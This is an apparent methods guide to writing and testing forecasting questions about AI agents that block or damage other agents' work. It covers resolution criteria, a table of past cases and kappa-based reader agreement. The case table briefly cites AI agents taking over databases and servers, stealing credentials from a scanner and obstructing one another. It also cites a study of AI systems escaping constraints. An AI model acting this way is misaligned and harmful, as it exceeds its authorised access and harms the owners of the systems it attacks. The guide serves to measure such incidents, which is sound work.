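> Criteria: This question resolves Yes if public evidence shows all of the following, and otherwise resolves No. (1) Two organizations had each deployed an AI agent, meaning a system in which a machine-learning model carries out several steps towards a goal through tools, permissions or accounts that somebody has given it. (2) Between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2027, one agent blocked, undid, disabled or damaged the other's work by acting on the other agent or on its files, accounts, messages or orders. (3) A machine-learning model selected that action. No person chose or approved it after the agent received its task, and no person had told the agent to attack or obstruct the other. (4) That action and any response to it caused at least $100,000 in losses by March 31, 2028.
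>
> Fine print on losses: Losses are repair costs, refunds, lost sales and stolen money, in 2026 US dollars, added up over everybody affected. Changes in share prices do not count. The amount must come from a court, a regulator or a named organization that bore the loss. If their figures differ, the resolver will use a court's figure if there is one, and otherwise a regulator's.
>
> Fine print on proof: Any one of these is enough to establish who or what acted: (a) a statement by the deployer that its own system took the action, if the deployer is named or an outside investigator has checked its logs; (b) a conclusion by a court, regulator or government investigation; (c) technical reports by two organizations that examined original evidence independently, unless a named party with access to the evidence disputes the fact and gives a reason that others can check. If a named deployer states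 that no person chose, approved or ordered the action, the resolver will accept this unless public evidence contradicts it.
>
> Fine print on exclusions: The question excludes contests that every deployer agreed to, tests whose effects stayed inside a test environment, weapons used in armed conflict, accidental collisions, routine blocking of unwanted messages, removal of obsolete material, and episodes that somebody arranged to produce a conflict.
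>
> Source: The resolver may use any public source. An entry in an incident database is neither necessary nor sufficient.
>
> Dates: Forecasting opens on January 1, 2027 and closes on December 31, 2027. Evidence must be public by March 31, 2028.
>
> Fallback: If a source has disappeared, the resolver may use a copy archived by March 31, 2028.

This draft measures how often agents from different organizations get into expensive conflicts that nobody ordered. Clause 3 applies only to the agent whose action counts, so an episode can still qualify if a dairy's agent cancels an order on its own and a supermarket employee approves the retaliation.

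The draft question would not count conflicts inside one company, conflicts that people ordered, conflicts that both companies keep quiet, or a four-hour outage if nobody puts a dollar figure on it. A threshold that could be met in several ways would count that outage, but Metaculus advises removing any complicating detail that doesn't make a question more insightful, and an insurer mainly needs the dollar figure.

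If no newspaper or database reports a candidate, the resolver can finish in minutes. A real candidate could take a day to assess, because the resolver would have to compare two companies' statements and then check who bore which losses.

### The count question

> Headline: How many 2027 incidents in which one AI system acted against another will the AI Incident Database list by April 1, 2028?
>
> Criteria: The answer is the number of incident IDs that meet all of these conditions in the database's latest downloadable snapshot dated April 1, 2028 or earlier. (1) The incident date is in 2027. (2) The implicated systems include "AI agent systems". (3) The title or description states or alleges that one AI system blocked, disabled or damaged another, or tried to take it over.
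>
> Fine print: This question tracks the AI Incident Database, regardless of what other sources report. Each incident ID counts once, even if one covers a campaign and another covers part of it. If all the reports attached to an incident contradict its listed date, the date in the reports applies. The resolver will not use the reports for anything else. If the database has renamed the tag, the new name applies. Later changes do not count. Forecasters may give any whole number from 0 to 20, or "more than 20".
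>
> Source: The AI Incident Database's public snapshots.
>
> Dates: Forecasting opens on January 1, 2027 and closes on March 31, 2028.
>
> Fallback: If the latest snapshot is from before February 1, 2028, the resolver will count the entries on the database's website on April 8, 2028 and save copies of them. If the website is unavailable that day, the resolver will annul the question.

A snapshot lets anyone repeat the count years later, although Atherton and McGregor warn that snapshots may lag behind the live site. Tags on 2027 incidents should be fairly complete, because their guide has editors give each new incident a reusable system class whenever the evidence supports one. Comparing 2027 with 2024 would be unreliable because older records may lack the tag.

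The draft measures what the editors publish about AI systems acting against each other. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm. If the answer rises from two to six the following year, agents may have become more aggressive, or companies may have tripled the number of agents they run.

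Entries also differ enormously in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries in the database for 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Together, these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, almost all from two entries that summarized a widespread problem.

At about 60 new incidents a month, the database would add roughly 900 between January 2027 and March 2028. If 7% of them concern agents or cybersecurity, as in the summer of 2026, the resolver would have to read only about 65 short descriptions.

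### The panel question

> Headline: Will a panel of three experts find that an AI agent acted against another automated system in 2027 without a person choosing the action?
>
> Criteria: This question resolves Yes if at least two panel members find that, between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2027, an AI agent blocked, undid, disabled or damaged the work of another automated system, or tried to take that system over. The two systems must have had separate instructions or different deployers, and either the other system must have responded or somebody must have suffered a loss. Otherwise the question resolves No. An AI agent is a system in which a machine-learning model carries out several steps towards a goal through tools, permissions or accounts that somebody has given it. An automated system is any software or machine that acts without a person choosing each action.
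>
> Standard of proof: For each episode, every member will write down the probability that an AI agent took the action and the probability that, if so, no person chose or approved it after the agent received its task. A member may vote Yes only if the first is at least 90% and the second at least 70%. Members must name the public evidence behind each figure.
>
> Fine print: The question excludes contests that every deployer agreed to, tests whose effects stayed inside a test environment, weapons used in armed conflict, accidental collisions, routine blocking of unwanted messages, removal of obsolete material, and episodes that somebody arranged to produce a conflict.
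>
> Panel: [Name], [name] and [name], with [name] in reserve. Members will disclose any ties to AI developers. They may not forecast on this question or trade on a similar one.
>
> Source: The panel may use any evidence that is public by June 30, 2028. Anyone may send the panel candidate episodes by that date.
>
> Dates: Forecasting opens on January 1, 2027 and closes on December 31, 2027. The panel will publish its votes and reasons by July 31, 2028.
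>
> Fallback: The reserve replaces a member who cannot serve. If fewer than three members remain, Metaculus's administrators will apply the same criteria and standard of proof.

The writer has to fill in the names before the question opens, because forecasters will want to know how strict the members are.

The panel estimates two probabilities because good evidence about who acted often comes with poor evidence about why. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) assessed who acted and why separately for 18 incidents in which AI systems had broken rules or escaped constraints. They also use words such as "believed" to describe the content of an agent's written reasoning, without claiming anything about its mental state, and the panel should do the same.

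The 90% and 70% levels are judgment calls. The 70% level is lower because records rarely rule out a private instruction. Shambaugh's estimates for the matplotlib agent, 95% and about 79%, would meet both levels, although that agent's target was a person. The same evidence does not meet the loss question's standard.

This draft covers much more than the loss question. It includes conflicts between one company's agents and conflicts in which one side is an ordinary program, and it sets no minimum loss. Its answer is also more subjective, since another panel might decide differently.

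This draft takes by far the most work to resolve. Each panel member might need a day for every serious candidate, so five candidates would take 15 working days in total. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of 487 records, could save the panel some searching because it separates cases in which a real party suffered a real consequence from demonstrations.

### Results on past cases

The table applies each draft to eleven past cases and one invented case, as if the cases and their evidence had appeared within the draft's dates. For the count question, "Yes" means the case would probably add an entry to the total under the database's published rules. The database may have no actual entry for a case, or the entry may predate the current rules.

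The invented case is a larger version of the milk dispute, in which 400 shops lose $1,000 each and both firms publish their logs. If a draft question resolves No for every real case, testing it on an invented case that should resolve Yes can show whether it is strict or impossible to satisfy.

| Case | Loss question | Count question | Panel question |
|---|---|---|---|
| $23.7 million book | No: fixed rules, no AI agents | No: no agent tag | No: no AI agent |
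| FrescoBot and Mathbot | No: no AI agents | No: too little harm for an entry | No: no AI agent |
| Waymo car and delivery robot | No: accidental collision | No: driving systems have another tag | No: accidental collision |
| Three rival Claude agents | No: effects stayed inside a test | No: laboratory tests normally get no entry | No: effects stayed inside a test |
| hackerbot-claw and the Claude reviewer | No: no loss | Unclear: editors might see only a blocked attempt | Unclear: doubt that the attacker was an AI |
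| GTG-1002 espionage | No: no second AI agent | No: no second AI system | Yes: Claude took over databases, and the owners suffered losses |
| Hugging Face intrusion | No: the company's AI only raised an alert | No: the target was a company's servers | Yes: agents took over servers, and the company suffered losses |
| Obstruction among OpenAI's agents | No: one deployer | Unclear: a short description might omit it | Yes: separate instructions, and agents blocked transfers |
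| Claude and the malware scanner | No: the scanner was not an AI agent | No: no second AI system | Yes: the scanner's owner lost credentials |
| Mythos 5 and the maintainer's Claude agent | No: no loss | Unclear: a short description might omit the second AI | No: no response or loss |
| Ukrainian drone interceptors | No: weapons in armed conflict | No: editors are unlikely to list it as harm | No: weapons in armed conflict |
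| Larger milk dispute (invented) | Yes: all four clauses | Yes: two agents and a reported loss | Yes: each cancelled the other's orders |

No real case resolves the loss question as Yes, though several come close. The obstruction among OpenAI's agents doesn't count because one company ran them all, and the attack on the Claude reviewer doesn't count because the reviewer won. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a question may be overspecified when partial matches far outnumber full ones.

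That warning is fair, but an insurer needs the question to include the loss. Forecasters can also start from the count of zero cases in two years. Under the rule of adding 0.5 to the count, this implies a 22% chance of at least one case in 2027. The proof requirement lowers that chance, while the growing use of agents raises it.

In the count question, all three unclear results come from the database rather than the events. Reading the attached reports would settle two of them, but it would take the resolver days instead of hours. The writer can accept this uncertainty because forecasters know from the start that they are predicting what editors will write.

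### Repairing the panel question

The panel question has a serious fault. It has in effect become a question about whether an AI agent will hack anything in 2027. Three of its five Yes results are GTG-1002, the Hugging Face intrusion and the malware scanner, and few people would describe any of these as a clash between two systems. They count because "another automated system" covers almost every computer. A database, for example, answers requests without a person choosing each answer, so the question resolves Yes if an AI agent breaks into one and the owner suffers a loss.

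The faulty part of the criteria reads:

To count, an incident must involve an AI agent that blocked, undid, disabled or damaged the work of another automated system, or tried to take that system over. The two systems must have had separate instructions or different deployers, and either the other system must have responded or somebody must have suffered a loss.

The revised version is:

> ...an AI agent blocked, undid, disabled or damaged the work of a second system, or tried to take over that system. The two systems must have had separate instructions or different deployers. The second system must have been either (a) an AI agent that responded to the action, or whose deployer or users suffered a loss because of it; or (b) another automated system that itself resisted or reversed the action. Alerting a person does not count as resisting. A server, database or account that only held data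 or ran the attacker's commands does not count as a second system.

The headline has to change too, because "acted against another automated system" is now broader than the criteria. "Clashed with another automated system" fits better.

With the new wording, GTG-1002, the Hugging Face intrusion and the malware scanner all become No, because nothing on the defending side is known to have done more than raise an alert. The obstruction among OpenAI's agents and the larger milk dispute remain Yes. The attack on the Claude reviewer stays unclear because we lack evidence about the attacker, which rewording the question can't fix.

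Under route (b), the question still counts a case where an AI agent disables a virus scanner that has tried to stop it. That may well happen in 2027, and some forecasters will think it too ordinary to count. A writer who wants to count only conflicts between AIs can delete route (b) and the word "either", but resolving the question would then require proof about the software on both sides.

### Checking that readers agree

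One person wrote the verdicts in the table, and another reader might interpret the same clauses differently. Before opening a question, the writer should give the draft and a set of case files to two people who did not help write it. Each reader decides every case alone and notes which clause they based the decision on. An unproved case counts as No, as it would in the real question.

Suppose the readers classify 20 cases with these results:

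| | Second reader: Yes | Second reader: No |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: Yes | 6 | 3 |
| First reader: No | 2 | 9 |

The two readers agree on 15 of the 20 cases, so raw agreement is 75%, but some of that would occur by chance. The first reader said Yes to 9 cases (45%) and the second to 8 (40%). If they had given those answers at random, they would on average have both said Yes to 0.45 × 0.40 = 18% of cases and both said No to 0.55 × 0.60 = 33%, for a total of 51%.

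Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the readers achieved. With *p*ₒ for observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect.

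The correction matters most when one answer is rare, as Yes will be for conflicts between agents. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled how organizations responded to AI incidents in 300 records. Kappa was 0.76 over all the labels together but only 0.17 for one rare label, even though the two people agreed on that label in 97% of records. Two people would get these figures for the rare label if one applied it to five records, the other applied it to six, and only one record was on both lists. They would agree on 291 records, nearly all of them easy, but on only one of the ten that at least one of them had given the label.

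For the same reason, the writer should look separately at the cases that at least one reader called Yes. In the 20-case example there are 11 of these, and the readers agreed on six, or 55%. That is more worrying than the 75% agreement across all 20 cases, because a single qualifying case can resolve the loss question or the panel question.

### Published agreement figures

In the closest published equivalent to testing a forecasting question, Mengesha and colleagues asked people whether incidents in a database matched a written question. Three people judged incidents against a question about injuries and self-driving vehicles, and agreement between pairs averaged a kappa of 0.56. Four people did the same for a question about chatbots and self-harm, with an average kappa of 0.68.

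On the self-driving question, the raters agreed more about each part than about the whole. Kappa was 0.67 for whether the right kind of vehicle was involved and 0.80 for whether the right kind of harm had occurred, but 0.56 for whether an incident met both conditions. This suggests that agreement could be low on the loss question, which has four clauses. On the chatbot question, however, kappa was lower for the subject alone (0.51) than for the whole question.

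Mengesha and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old model, as an extra rater. Its average kappa with the human raters was 0.69 on the self-driving question and 0.81 on the chatbot question, higher than the humans' agreement with each other. They call this a sanity check because it was a single run and one perfect score suggested a rater might have seen the model's answers. Still, a model costs little to use as a third reader, and its disagreements with people may point to a vague clause.

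Other studies report higher agreement, but on easier tasks. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.95 between two of its authors, who sorted 139 incidents into low and high autonomy according to whether the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions. For 12 types of failure, kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93. The autonomy result is encouraging for tests based on a person's involvement in particular actions. But the two coders had developed the categories themselves and coded only incidents that had already passed a screening.

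Much of the disagreement may come from that screening. In *The CASE Framework* (2026), which classified agent failures by cause, coders seem to have disagreed mainly about whether a case showed autonomous, multi-step behavior at all. Question writers can't screen out disputed cases in advance, because the resolver has to decide whether they qualify.

Severity is also hard to judge consistently. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reports on 150 incidents from a larger set involving children. Agreement was acceptable on the category of harm but only moderate on the type of failure and on which cases were among the worst. A dollar threshold avoids some of this disagreement, provided someone publishes a figure.

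Perfect agreement on a small sample is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that its author and a second reader agreed on all 20 incidents, for a kappa of 1.00. Two readers who disagree on 14% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on 20 in a row.

The second reader also needs to work without seeing the first reader's answers, because people who can see an answer tend to accept it. *The Agent Incident Registry* rightly reports no agreement figure, since the second person to check each record could see the existing labels.

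### When to stop a question from opening

A question with a kappa below 0.6 shouldn't open. That limit is a convention, but it is achievable, since the chatbot question met it. The self-driving question (0.56) and the 20-case example (0.49) would both need another draft.

Twenty cases are too few to apply the limit precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the example's 0.49 runs from about 0.10 to 0.88. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), an analysis of security risks, reports a kappa of 0.20 between experts' rankings and incident data. With only 17 items, its 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could have been chance. A result of 0.65 on 20 cases justifies going ahead carefully, but a platform that plans a long series of questions should test 50 or more.

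A single disagreement can justify stopping even when kappa is high. If the readers disagree about the obstruction among OpenAI's agents, the panel question isn't ready, because the next major case may closely resemble that one.

The readers' notes on which clause decided each case show what to fix. Suppose three of the five disagreements in the example came from one clause, such as the one on whether refusing an instruction counts as a response. If a clearer clause had resolved those three, agreement would have risen to 90% and kappa to about 0.80. The writer then has to test the new wording on fresh cases, because a clause written to settle three known disputes will settle them even if it doesn't work on others.

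Some disagreement will remain. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between people classifying incidents but didn't remove it, partly because people brought different experiences. In one classification scheme they describe, people save the passage and the reasoning behind each label. A resolver should do the same, so that anyone who disputes the outcome can see which sentence the resolver relied on.

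### A working checklist

1. Write down who will use the forecast and what decision it should inform.
2. Collect about 30 cases with their sources. Include near misses, and invent some that should clearly count.
3. Define the two systems, the action that makes the episode a conflict, and the response or loss that must follow.
4. Decide whether one side or both must be AI, and which human choices or approvals disqualify an action.
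5. State what evidence proves each fact, and make unproved cases resolve No.
6. Choose between asking what happened and asking what a source will list. Name the source and a fallback.
7. Set the threshold, the event window and a later deadline for evidence, all with absolute dates.
8. Exclude contests, contained tests and staged episodes. Say who resolves the question, and bar them from forecasting on it.
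9. Run the draft on ten of the cases, note the deciding clause for each, and repair any clause that gives a result you can't defend.
10. Give the other 20 cases to two readers working separately. If kappa is below 0.6, rewrite the draft and test it on new cases.
11. Compare the headline with the final criteria, delete any detail that doesn't earn its place, and open the question.
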